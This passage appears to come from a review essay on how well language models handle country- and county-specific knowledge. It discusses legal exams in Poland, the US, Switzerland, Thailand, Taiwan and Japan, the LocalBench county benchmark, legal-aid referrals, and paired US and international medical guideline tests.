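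Relying on one main annotator is a smaller problem. A second annotator independently labelled 150 responses and agreed with the first on 125. That much disagreement could shift individual figures by several points, but could not plausibly explain why China's rules appeared in 51% of answers to Chinese prompts and 4% of answers to English ones. The small number of models leaves more doubt about the size of the gap. For the American models with no system prompt, the estimated gap is 42.5 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 65.

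The researchers also couldn't see everything that four of the models received, because they used them through the companies' own services, which may add hidden instructions. But Llama and the two Qwen models ran on the researchers' own machines and showed the same pattern, so hidden instructions can't be the whole explanation.

Finished products may also pass on the user's location. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) studied this with 300 English questions and web search switched on. ChatGPT's sources followed the location that an application declared, down to the city, and ignored the internet connection. Gemini's sources followed the country of the connection and ignored the declared location. The woman in Hamburg might therefore get German sources from one product and not from another, although the study didn't test questions in Chinese. Location can also mislead,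 since German rules would be the wrong ones if she asked about her mother's pension in China.

### Whether to ask

A model could settle both of her questions by asking which country they are about, but models seldom do. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that more than half of 5,000 real queries lacked critical information, and that models asked for it in fewer than 11% of those cases. Models can ask more often when the gap is obvious. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT asked for a ZIP code or city in response to 63% of the "near me" questions when no location was declared.

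Extra questions take time, and Wang and Suresh point out that they may burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. The questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied, but spent less time reading the responses (55 seconds against 81) and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision the chatbot had asked about. Similarly, a user who has just told a chatbot "Germany" may be quicker to believe a wrong German deadline.

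The experiment kept the number of mistakes the same in both groups, whereas asking for a location should reduce them. If acceptance rises from 39% to 52%, asking has to remove more than a quarter of the errors before users accept fewer wrong answers overall. In the Hong Kong test, naming the place and the code removed only about 11% of errors on average, which would not be enough. Asking would very probably remove enough errors on the unemployment question, since half of the answers would otherwise come from the wrong country. This calculation is rough, because people may check a legal deadline more carefully than a shopping suggestion, but it suggests that a model should ask only when the answer varies greatly from place to place.

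A model can also give some help before it asks. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) discusses a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating and who doesn't give a location. The paper criticizes both an answer that states one deadline for everybody and a bare refusal to give legal advice. It favors an answer that offers to explain the usual steps for requesting a repair, and asks for the location and the date of notice before giving a deadline. When a model answers for a single country, Wang and Suresh recommend that it name the country at the start. "Under the rules in mainland China" would probably have been enough to warn the woman in Hamburg, though the researchers haven't yet tested whether users notice such labels.

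## Legal tests with human lawyers as the yardstick

Unlike the Australian and three-city tests, some legal tests measure models against a human standard, either lawyers' scores on the same questions or an exam's pass mark. Two such tests from 2025 had opposite results. In Poland, three models failed an exam for people who decide disputes over public contracts. In the United States, ChatGPT and three legal AI products outscored lawyers on legal research.

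### An exam for Polish adjudicators

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears appeals from companies that think a public body ran a tender unlawfully, for example by wrongly rejecting their bid. Candidates for membership must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience in public procurement and civil law. In 2025 they competed for 13 places.

The Polish Public Procurement Office wanted to know whether models could help the Chamber with its work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) therefore tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion weights, on the two written parts of the 2025 exam after the real candidates had finished. The models had the same time limits as the candidates, and the researchers could not correct the models' answers.

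The first part was a knowledge test of 50 multiple-choice questions. The candidates answered from memory, but the models could draw on a library of judgments, official summaries and commentary on the procurement law. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40%, largely because a rate limit let it finish only 30 questions, of which it got 20 right. The study gives no pass mark for this part, but the examining committee had expected more than 90%.

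In the second part, candidates had two hours to write a judgment. Passing required 50 points out of 100 and no "cardinal errors". The case was about a company whose bid had been rejected over an incomplete document. The right decision was to uphold the company's appeal, because the buyer should have asked the company to supply what was missing. The buyer had said its specifications could change, which had led to the gap. A good judgment also had to cover smaller points, such as why the appeal was on time: the ten-day deadline fell on a Saturday and so moved to Monday.

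The committee gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and found disqualifying errors in all three judgments. Claude reached largely the right outcome but got little credit for it, because the exam is marked mainly on applying the law correctly. None of the models got any of the 30 points for legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4.1 relied on largely irrelevant earlier rulings and, according to the committee, "invented a problem not present in the case". The committee also worried that GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional enough to mislead an inexperienced lawyer.

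The researchers then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Committee's mark | GPT-4o's mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o gave all three far more than 50 points and hardly distinguished Bielik's judgment from the others. For legal provisions, it gave each model 28 points out of 30. Anyone who saw only the automated marks would have concluded that all three models could draft these judgments well. Newer graders can do much better, at least in some subjects. *GradeLegal* (2026) reports that GPT-5, given a sample solution and a rubric, agreed with human markers of German public law exams about as closely as the humans agreed with each other.

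The committee's marks have weaknesses too. Its members knew that AI had written the judgments, because the researchers couldn't legally get the exam questions early enough to arrange blind marking. The members said the judgments were so much worse than the candidates' that knowing this made no difference. But the study doesn't report the candidates' marks, so readers can compare the models with the pass mark but not with the candidates.

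The judgments also came from a system the researchers had built around the models. It split the case into allegations, searched for similar rulings and assembled part of the text from fixed sentences. All three judgments named the wrong panel of adjudicators, which the researchers attribute to gaps in their team's knowledge of procedure. The same models might have done better if procurement lawyers had helped more with the system's design.

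### American research questions

The legal research edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared four AI products with lawyers. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models on professional work, collected 200 questions about federal and state law, with reference answers, with help from large American law firms. It later dropped one question because of an error. Some questions could be answered with a single figure from a financial regulation, while one required a survey of hospital rules in all 50 states. Each question included an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law", so the products didn't have to work out the jurisdiction.

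The products were ChatGPT, which could search the web, and three built for legal research: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The lawyers came from one American firm and had experience researching for clients. They had two weeks and could use any tool except generative AI. Legal Tech Monitor reports that they averaged about 23 minutes per question. Vals AI doesn't say how senior they were or which states they practised in. They were local experts in American law as a whole, though none of them could have been a local expert in the law of all 50 states.

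At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the authority of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69% overall and the products 74–78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71%, ChatGPT 80% and the legal products 79–81%, according to Legal Tech Monitor.

The legal products' advantage over ChatGPT was in citing authoritative sources, where they averaged 76% and ChatGPT averaged 70%. Vals AI attributes this to the products' legal databases. ChatGPT cited better sources only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web.

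One of the published questions was whether the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, has authority over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers scored 18% and the products 80–100%, because the lawyers gave the general definition and one weak case but didn't explain the exceptions. Vals AI thinks that the lawyers' brief answers lowered their scores throughout the test. The lawyers scored zero less often than the products, so they were less often completely wrong.

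The other question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers scored 100% and the products between 3% and 80%. The question didn't explain "sponsor", but the lawyers understood that it was about selling securities because they knew how people in that business use the word. Some of the products answered as if it were about real estate.

Some of the other published figures are inconsistent. According to Vals AI, the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by 31 points on average, and where the lawyers won, it was by 9 points. That would make the products' overall lead about 21 points, but their lead in the overall scores is 5 to 9 points. The overall scores seem safer to use, since they agree with the separate accuracy figures.

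The selection of products may also have made AI look better than it is. Companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the largest providers of legal research, didn't take part, and vLex withdrew. This makes the study a poor guide to legal products in general. The selection matters less for the comparison between ChatGPT and the lawyers, although OpenAI could have withdrawn too.

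### A Swiss test without lawyers' answers

*Swiss-Bench SBP-002* (Uenal, 2026) reports much lower scores for Switzerland than the 80% accuracy in the American study. The test has 395 questions about Swiss law and regulation, with 150 in German, 148 in French and 97 in Italian. In March 2026, ten models answered them without retrieval. The best, Qwen 3.5 Plus, got 38.2% fully correct, and the worst, Mistral Large 3, got 12.9%.

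Three AI models graded each answer for legal accuracy (*A*), citations (*C*) and completeness (*K*), giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The combined score was

S = 0.5*A* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*K*

and an answer counted as correct if *S* was at least 0.8. An answer that stated the law accurately and completely but cited no valid provision would score 0.7, so it would not count. This is a demanding standard for a model that can't look anything up.

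The test would be demanding for a lawyer too, but no Swiss lawyer took it, so nobody knows what a good score would be. The models averaged 44% on general federal law and only 8% on the financial market regulator's rules. A Swiss lawyer working from memory might also do badly on the regulator's circulars, while one who could look them up might get nearly everything right. The models could therefore be ahead of typical lawyers or far behind specialists.

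An independent legal expert checked 100 of the reference answers. The expert found no legal errors but rated only 73 fully correct, because the others lacked page references or didn't distinguish Swiss law clearly enough from German law. This is good evidence that the answer key is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the questions the expert would have answered correctly without seeing the key.

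The scores can still be used to compare models on the same questions. On the 58 questions that tested whether a model could tell Swiss law from similar European rules, scores ranged from 17% for GPT-oss 120B to 69% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The scores are harder to compare across languages. The models averaged 32% in Italian and 19% in German, but about 31% of the Italian questions were of the two easiest types, compared with 7% of the German ones.

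The scores also understate what the best models of the time could do, because Uenal left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 for reasons of cost and time. Uenal calls all ten models tested "frontier models", but they included GPT-4o, which was almost two years old.

### Bar exams in Asia

Several national exams give a clearer human standard, and some of the results come from newer models. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairest comparison, a mock Thai bar exam from early 2026. Three trained bar examiners wrote three new essay questions on partnership and company law, so no model could have seen them. Forty-two people preparing for the bar wrote answers by hand in three hours, without aids. Eight models answered without search, and the researchers copied their answers into the same kind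 of booklet. The examiners didn't know that AI had taken part.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20 out of 30, one point less than the best human, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16. The usual pass mark is 15, so all three passed, although the paper's text reports only two passes. The other five models scored between 8 and 12. The human average was 12, and 15 of the 42 candidates passed. The best models did better than most candidates, but the candidates were not yet established lawyers. The test had only three questions, so one poor answer makes a large difference. GPT-5.4 Pro got 2 out of 10 on partnership liability, where Gemini got 9.

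In Taiwan, future lawyers sit the same essay questions as future judges and prosecutors, but the exams weight the subjects differently and have different pass marks. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on these questions. Five, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, reached the pass mark for lawyers, which is roughly the top third of people who sit the essay stage. None reached the pass mark for judges and prosecutors, which is roughly the top 5–10%.

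Official examiners marked the human answers, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the models' answers. If these two graders were too generous, as GPT-4o was in Poland, some of the five passes may not be real, and the models that missed the judges' threshold would have missed it by more than their marks show.

The highest scores come from Japan. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of the 2026 bar exam. The pass mark was 99, and test takers averaged 118. Claude also scored 173 on the 2024 exam, which had been public for two years, so it may have seen the answers in training. But it did almost as well on the 2026 exam, which became public only in the middle of this year. The paper doesn't say whether Claude had retrieval for the exam.

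GPT-4.1, one of the models in the Polish study, had done far worse on the same 2024 exam paper. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (Shin, 2026) reports that it averaged 67 points, when the pass mark was 93. Part of the difference comes from the prompts, since GPT-4.1 had to answer without reasoning, while the prompt in the later study asked for a brief analysis first. But the rise of 106 points is so large that newer models probably account for much of it.

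*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models with six legal professionals on multiple-choice questions about Chinese law. The professionals averaged 88%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 64–65%. DeepSeek-R1 is now almost two years old and most of the other models were small, so the 23-point gap may well have closed. Nobody can tell from the Japanese scores, because the questions and the law are different.

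### Why the Polish and American results differ

The table shows how much the tests vary in what they compare models with.

| Test | Best general-purpose model | Human standard | Who marked the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, written judgment | GPT-4.1, 37 of 100 | Pass mark of 50 | Exam committee, not blind |
| United States, research | ChatGPT, 80% accuracy | Lawyers at one firm, 71% | Lawyers and librarians, blind |
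| Switzerland, regulation | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 38% correct | None | Three AI models |
| Thailand, essays | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 20 of 30 | Pass mark of 15, candidates' average 12 | Bar examiners, blind |
| Taiwan, essays | Qwen3-235B, above the lawyers' threshold but below the judges' | Two official thresholds | Two AI models |
| Japan, multiple choice | Claude Opus 5.5, 171 of 175 | Pass mark of 99, candidates' average 118 | Official answer key |
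| China, multiple choice | DeepSeek-R1, 64–65% | Six professionals, 88% | Answer key |

Model age is unlikely to explain why models failed in Poland and did well in the United States. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, and Vals AI collected ChatGPT's answers in July 2025. Age does affect how well either result applies to today's models. The Japanese scores suggest that a 2026 model would do much better on the Polish knowledge test. They are weaker evidence about the written judgment, since they come from multiple-choice questions.

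Access to sources doesn't easily explain the difference either. The models in the Polish test could search a legal library while the candidates worked from memory, whereas both ChatGPT and the American lawyers could look things up. If access to sources were the main factor, the models should have had a greater advantage in Poland.

Retrieval quality may matter more. The Polish system looked for passages with similar wording and sometimes found provisions from the wrong statute. After the exam, Karp and colleagues repeated the knowledge test with a simple search of the statutes that used both the question and the possible answers. GPT-4.1 rose from 74% to 84% and Bielik from 70% to 78%, but Claude scored only 54%, below the 64% it scored without retrieval. The researchers didn't repeat the written judgment with this search, so it's unclear whether better retrieval would have helped there.

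The type of task is a more likely explanation. Most of the American questions had a known answer and a source where a lawyer could find it. In the Polish judgment, the models had to decide which facts mattered, choose the provisions, apply them and write the result in the form the Chamber uses. GPT-4.1 was good at the more mechanical parts of this work. In a separate check on 101 cases, it extracted details such as dates and fees with about 98% accuracy.

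Claude Opus 5.5 shows a similar contrast within Japanese law. Shin also asked it to review contract clauses on behalf of a start-up, and compared its answers with points from an official commentary. It covered 47.5% of the points, although it got almost 98% of the marks in the bar exam. Claude graded its own reviews, so 47.5% may be too high. But the two percentages are on different scales. No lawyer reviewed the same clauses, and a good one might also have missed many of the points.

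The human standards also differed. The Polish pass mark was meant for specialists who would decide cases, while Vals AI used lawyers from one firm who answered questions on many subjects. Such differences can determine whether a model passes, as in the Taiwanese results, where the same models' answers were good enough for a lawyer but not for a judge.

Examiners can also disagree about what a good answer is. In the Thai study, three examiners gave the same essay 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10. The essay reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section, and the marking rules didn't specify how serious that omission was. A more lenient Polish committee might have given GPT-4.1 some of the 30 points for legal provisions. Thirteen of them would have raised its score to 50, but it would still have failed because of its cardinal errors.

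Place may have contributed too. Polish procurement law is a narrow subject in a language with much less text online than English, so models have probably seen less about it. But no study here gave one model comparable tasks in Polish and American law, so the regional gap is unknown. The strongest models can do better than most local candidates outside the United States, as they did on the Thai exam, even on new essay questions and without retrieval. To find out how much place matters, researchers could have the same 2026 model write judgments in matched Polish and American cases and have local examiners mark them blind alongside judgments by local lawyers.

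## Knowledge of a single county or town in the United States

Models are trained on more text about the United States than about any other country, but much of it concerns national matters or large cities. The country has more than 3,000 counties, and many produce little text. A model could do well on American law as a whole, as ChatGPT did in the legal research study by Vals AI, and still have very little information about a particular county.

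### What LocalBench asks

Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, tested this with 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. They divide local knowledge into three kinds. Physical knowledge comes from living in a place and moving around it. Cognitive knowledge covers its culture, history and environment. Relational knowledge concerns people's ties to the place and to each other. These are examples of each, slightly reworded:

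| Kind | Question | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | What percentage of the county's employed residents worked in the county in 2022? | Official statistics |
| Cognitive | In what year did a monitoring programme start tracking Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park? | Local news |
| Relational | How many ballots did the county's voters cast in the 2020 election? | Official statistics |

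The labels are applied loosely. Anyone with the election results can answer the third question, even without ties to the county. Gao and colleagues took the answer to the second question, 2005, from a news report in Missoula County, Montana, although the park is in other counties.

Official statistics supplied 6,120 of the questions, covering 34 indicators for each of 180 counties. Half of these ask for a number and half ask for a comparison of two counties. Another 4,000 questions come from local forums on Reddit and 4,662 from local newspapers. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the Reddit and news questions, and a smaller model filtered out unsuitable ones. Two people checked 500 questions and mostly agreed with the filter.

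LocalBench's instructions to o3 excluded questions about what residents want or which businesses they like, because each question needed one verifiable answer. This requirement allowed automatic marking of thousands of answers, but it also excluded much of what a long-time resident knows and a newcomer doesn't. LocalBench can only test knowledge that somebody has already written down, so it leaves out the tacit knowledge that Polanyi described.

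### Scores and model size

The study's count of 13 models includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro twice each, with and without web search. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers to non-numerical questions and agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample of 200. A numerical answer was correct if it was within 2% of the official figure.

| Model | Non-numerical questions correct (%) | Numerical questions correct (%) |
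| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3 | 6.6 |
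| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 3.1 |

The numerical scores are very low, even though the figures are public. The scores are also less precise than the size of the benchmark suggests. Every numerical score in the study equals a whole number of questions out of 226, so the scores probably come from a subset of the roughly 3,060 numerical questions. If so, the best score is only six questions ahead of the next.

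GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both scored 6.2% on the numerical questions, but GPT-4o would have been safer to use. It answered only 39.8% of them and usually said it didn't know the rest, so it gave a wrong number about 34% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered every question and gave a wrong number about 94% of the time. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 0 means no connection.

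Larger models did not consistently do better. Among the Qwen models, the non-numerical score rose by almost 5 points between 8 billion and 14 billion weights, then stayed within a point up to 235 billion. Gao and colleagues say that larger models often did worse than smaller ones, but differences of less than a point are weak evidence for that. The largest Qwen model also uses only 22 billion of its weights for each word, so it is closer to the 32-billion model than its name suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Flash, which is presumably smaller, by 9 points.

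The researchers conclude that the numerical results are weak because of how current models are designed, not because the models lack training data or size. They didn't test this, and most of the numerical questions need hardly any reasoning. Giving a county's median household income, for example, depends on whether the model has stored the figure. The results fit the simpler explanation that Afolabi and colleagues gave for Nigerian statistics, which is that such figures are mostly in tables.

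LocalBench doesn't measure an expert gap, because no local people took the test, or a regional gap, because it has no matching questions about the country as a whole. In *NaijaFacts*, models got about half of the questions on American national statistics right, far more than the 15.5% in LocalBench. This suggests that models know less about counties than about the country, although the two tests used different models, questions and marking rules. LocalBench's main results combine urban and rural counties, so they don't show whether models know less about rural ones.

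### Opposite effects of web search

According to the study's summary, web search raised Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 percentage points and lowered the GPT models' accuracy by 11.4 points. The GPT figure is right for GPT-4.1, the only GPT model tested with search. The Gemini figure seems to be a mistake, because it is the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's own accuracy by 4.3 points.

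On numerical questions, however, search more than doubled GPT-4.1's score, from 6.2% to 15.5%, and left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged at 12.8%. Gemini therefore wasn't always better than GPT-4.1 at using search.

Gao and colleagues think the split is due mainly to how each model handles what it finds, and only partly to the quality of the search. A search for a small county may return a mixture of relevant pages, pages about somewhere else and pages that contradict what the model learned in training. A model that sorts these well will improve. Another may drop a correct answer from memory in favour of a bad page, or become unsure and give no answer. With search, both models answered about 92% of the non-numerical questions instead of all of them. This can't explain all of GPT-4.1's drop, because even if it had answered the remaining 7% correctly, it would still have scored about 4 points lower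 than without search.

The account is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of its search tool. Each company's model used a different search service, so GPT-4.1 may have received worse pages. The researchers could have tested this by giving both models the same pages, or by checking how often each search returned a page containing the answer. The pages may also have been hard for any search tool to find. The researchers note that search engines index small newspapers, forum threads and municipal reports incompletely.

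### Whether newer models would do better

LocalBench tested only models from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Later tests of related tasks suggest that some of its findings are out of date but that others may still hold.

The finding that web search hurt performance is probably the least likely to still hold. Search helped every model in Epstein's July 2026 test of Australian medical rules, though answers to questions drawn from Reddit threads may be harder to find than official rules.

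Newer models are also very accurate on some American figures. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests models on working out taxes and benefits for 100 American households. In its September results, GPT-6 Sol exactly matched the reference figure 95.0% of the time. This suggests that the design of language models does not prevent them from getting precise local figures right. But a tax bill follows from rules and a household's circumstances, so the result may not extend to figures that no rule gives, such as the number of public libraries in a county.

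Models are likely to do worse on figures they have to remember. Claude Opus 5 got 26% of the African statistics in *NaijaFacts* right. American counties are probably better documented than many African countries, so a 2026 model might score higher than that on LocalBench's numerical questions, but it is unlikely to get most of them right without search.

### Directing people to local help

The second American test includes current models and requires a more useful answer than a statistic. Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, which funds technology for people on low incomes, evaluated 23 models as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems, such as an eviction or a debt dispute. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported the results in November 2026.

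The evaluators developed 504 scenarios with legal-aid experts and kept half private to check the results. The other 252 involve the law of California, Louisiana, Maryland, New York, Texas or Virginia. In each scenario, GPT-5 played the person with the problem. The model being tested could ask questions and search the web before giving its final response. An automated grader called Decider v1.2 scored the whole exchange against an expert-written rubric.

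The models met 78–87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts. They met only 30–50% of the criteria for referrals when a scenario called for a specific service, such as a local legal-aid group or a court's self-help centre. The referral criteria may have been stricter, which could explain the gap, but the gap is large and appeared even though the models could search.

Qwen 3.8 Max had the highest overall score, at 76.4%, though its lead over the next two models was within the margin of error. No model reached 80%, the evaluators' threshold for a dependable first contact. *Vals Public Sector* reports similar scores on another Vals AI test, about food benefits for people on low incomes, where the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 77%.

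One common weakness was sending people to national directories, which 21 of the 23 models named in at least 70% of their final responses. If a tenant in Shreveport, Louisiana, has an eviction hearing next week, a directory gives her a list of programmes, but she still has to work out which of them covers her parish, whether her income is low enough and whether it takes eviction cases. She may run out of time or ring the wrong office first.

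### Looking things up or making a judgment

LocalBench mostly tests the ability to recall facts or look them up. A person with the right census table could answer hundreds of its questions without knowing anything else about the counties. A low score is a poor guide to whether a model would give sensible advice to a resident, particularly if the resident can supply the local facts.

The referral task requires both lookup and judgment. The name of the legal-aid office for Shreveport, its phone number and the parishes it covers are normally online, so a model that doesn't find them has failed at lookup. Giving only a directory to a person with a hearing next week is a failure of judgment. Models may favour directories because a directory is nearly always defensible, while a named office may have closed or may serve only the next parish. A model also needs the person's location before it can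 search. EconoTimes doesn't report how often the models asked for it, so some of the poor referrals could have happened because the models didn't ask, not because they searched badly.

Other facts that matter for a referral may not be online. A caseworker may know that one office has stopped taking eviction cases this month, or that the court's self-help centre is much quicker if people arrive before it opens. Models probably could not get credit for such knowledge in the simulated exchanges unless an expert had written it into the rubric.

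### Residents and caseworkers

It isn't clear that a local person would beat the models on LocalBench. A resident may know roughly how long people take to get to work, but if the average is 25 minutes, the answer has to fall between 24.5 and 25.5. Few residents could say what share of the county's cropland farmers fertilised in 2022, or when scientists began to monitor a glacier. They would probably do better on questions from the local forum, though someone from another part of the county might not have heard of the topic. A librarian who could look things up would be a more demanding comparison, and a fairer one for the models that had search.

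An experienced caseworker would very probably do better than 30–50% on referrals in their own county, because sending people to the right local office is part of the job. The same caseworker might do badly two counties away, and might explain an unfamiliar area of law less well than the models did. These are guesses, since Gao and colleagues did not test residents and EconoTimes reports no scores from caseworkers.

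Comparing caseworkers with models is difficult partly because, as Stanford Justice Innovation's *Quality Metrics for AI at Justice Tasks* notes, there are few standard rubrics for judging how well a professional answers a request for legal help. The paper proposes 22 criteria. Legal-aid lawyers, court self-help staff and managers of legal help websites reviewed them. Graders could use criteria like these to score caseworkers' and models' answers to the same scenarios, ideally without knowing which are which.

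Many people with these problems have no caseworker. A 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, according to EconoTimes. Legal-aid organisations turned away 49% of requests because they lacked resources. A model that explains the law well but gives a vague referral could therefore still be better than what most of these people have now. Better referrals would also help less than one would expect from the scores, because even the right office may have to turn the person away.

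## One patient, two sets of medical guidelines

Medicine allows a closer comparison between places than LocalBench did. Two countries' guidelines can recommend different treatments for the same patient, so researchers can change only the country and check whether the model's advice changes correctly.

Guidelines differ even though doctors everywhere can read the same trials. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of osteoporosis. Doctors who follow the American guideline estimate the risk of a fracture from bone density and FRAX, a calculator with about ten variables. Doctors in German-speaking countries use a tool that includes bone density, age, sex and about 50 other variables. The paper attributes such differences to social and economic conditions and subjective preferences, as well as to the evidence.

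*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used differences like these to test seven of Google's Gemini models. The researchers, nearly all of whom work at Google, took their material from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians with a long article on each condition. The US edition follows American guidelines. The International edition draws on American, British, European, Australasian and other guidelines, though some articles rely mainly on British and European sources.

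### A statin in one country but not the other

One of the study's examples is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and an otherwise low risk of heart disease. QRISK3, a British calculator, puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 4.5%. Her doctor has to decide whether to prescribe a statin, which lowers cholesterol.

In the United States, the answer is yes. The 2026 American guideline, reproduced in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), recommends a moderate-intensity statin for adults aged 40 to 75 who have diabetes but no diagnosed cardiovascular disease, whatever their calculated risk. In England, NICE, which writes the health service's guidelines, tells doctors to use QRISK3 for people with type 2 diabetes. NICE (2026) recommends atorvastatin, a common statin, when the score is 10% or more. Her score is lower, so an English doctor would not routinely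 start her on one.

The case tests local knowledge only because her age and risk put her where the two guidelines disagree. A model that applied only the American guideline would get the American version right and the English one wrong. If her risk were 12%, both guidelines would recommend a statin, and the model would be right in both countries.

### How the researchers made the pairs

BMJ Best Practice has paired US and International articles on 82 topics where the advice differs. Gemini 3.8 Flash turned these into test cases in three steps:

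1. It compared the two articles and listed differences in matters such as diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs, maximum doses and reasons for surgery. Its instructions were to ignore differences in wording, units and drug names, so acetaminophen and paracetamol counted as the same drug.
2. In a separate check, it reread both articles. It kept a difference only if it was real, would lead a clinician to a different decision, and earned at least 4 out of 5 for confidence.
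3. It wrote a patient for whom the difference was decisive, with one version set in the United States and the other abroad, for example in the United Kingdom. Each version had its own reference answer, which also listed the other edition's advice as something to avoid.

This produced 731 pairs, or about nine per topic. Each prompt named the country, whereas the models in Wang and Suresh's audit had to guess it.

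The models wrote a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan in their own words. Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting as an automated grader, then scored each plan against the reference answer on a four-point scale:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Follows the recommendation, or is a sound alternative | An equivalent drug from the same class |
| 3 | Less than ideal but safe | No routine monitoring |
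| 2 | Significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | No first-choice treatment |
| 1 | Direct risk of severe harm | An unsafe dose |

Only a score of 4 counts as adherent. For the paired cases, the grader also received a checklist and a description of how the editions differ. A plan that left the woman without a statin would fail the American version, probably with a 2, while one that started a statin would fail the English version, presumably with a 2 or 3, since the drug is fairly safe.

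### What the seven models scored

The researchers tested five Gemini Flash models, from 3 to 3.8, and two smaller Flash Lite models. All seven did better on the American versions, by 11.1 percentage points on average.

The average scores can be calculated from the changes that Bergamaschi and colleagues report. With the matching edition's article in the prompt, the models scored 82.4% on the American versions and 77.0% on the International ones. The International score was 18.9 points higher than without help, so the unaided score was 58.1%. The unaided American score was 11.1 points higher, at 69.2%. Web search raised the unaided International score by 4.2 points to 62.3% and lowered the American one by 0.4 points to 68.8%.

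| What the model had | US (%) | International (%) | Gap (points) | Both versions right, at least (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case and country only | 69.2 | 58.1 | 11.1 | 27.3 |
| Web search | 68.8 | 62.3 | 6.5 | 31.1 |
| Matching article | 82.4 | 77.0 | 5.4 | 59.4 |

The last column shows how far the models adapted to the country. Without help, they failed the American version in 30.8% of pairs and the International version in 41.9%, so they got both right in at least 27.3%. A model that ignored the country would seldom get both right, because the two reference answers conflict. So the models adapted their advice to the country in a good share of cases, but they also failed almost a third of the American versions.

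Web search narrowed the gap by about 40%, but it corrected only about one in ten failures on International versions, lowering the failure rate from 41.9% to 37.7%. The model wrote all its queries at once and received the top two Google results for each. The researchers think this method missed recent revisions and brought up competing American pages. A product that searches again after a poor first result might do better. Search helped much more in Epstein's test of Australian medical rules, where the answers were short and official.

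The matching article corrected 45% of the International failures and 43% of the American ones. Even with that article, the models were still wrong on 23% of the International versions. One reason is that a full article covers many kinds of patient, and the model has to find the part that applies. In the study's main test, on 3,200 American cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% with the full article and 96.2% with only the relevant section. In one of those cases, a patient with a trapped nerve in the back and weakness in the foot needed an MRI scan straight away. With the full article, the model usually delayed the scan because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain lasting less than six weeks.

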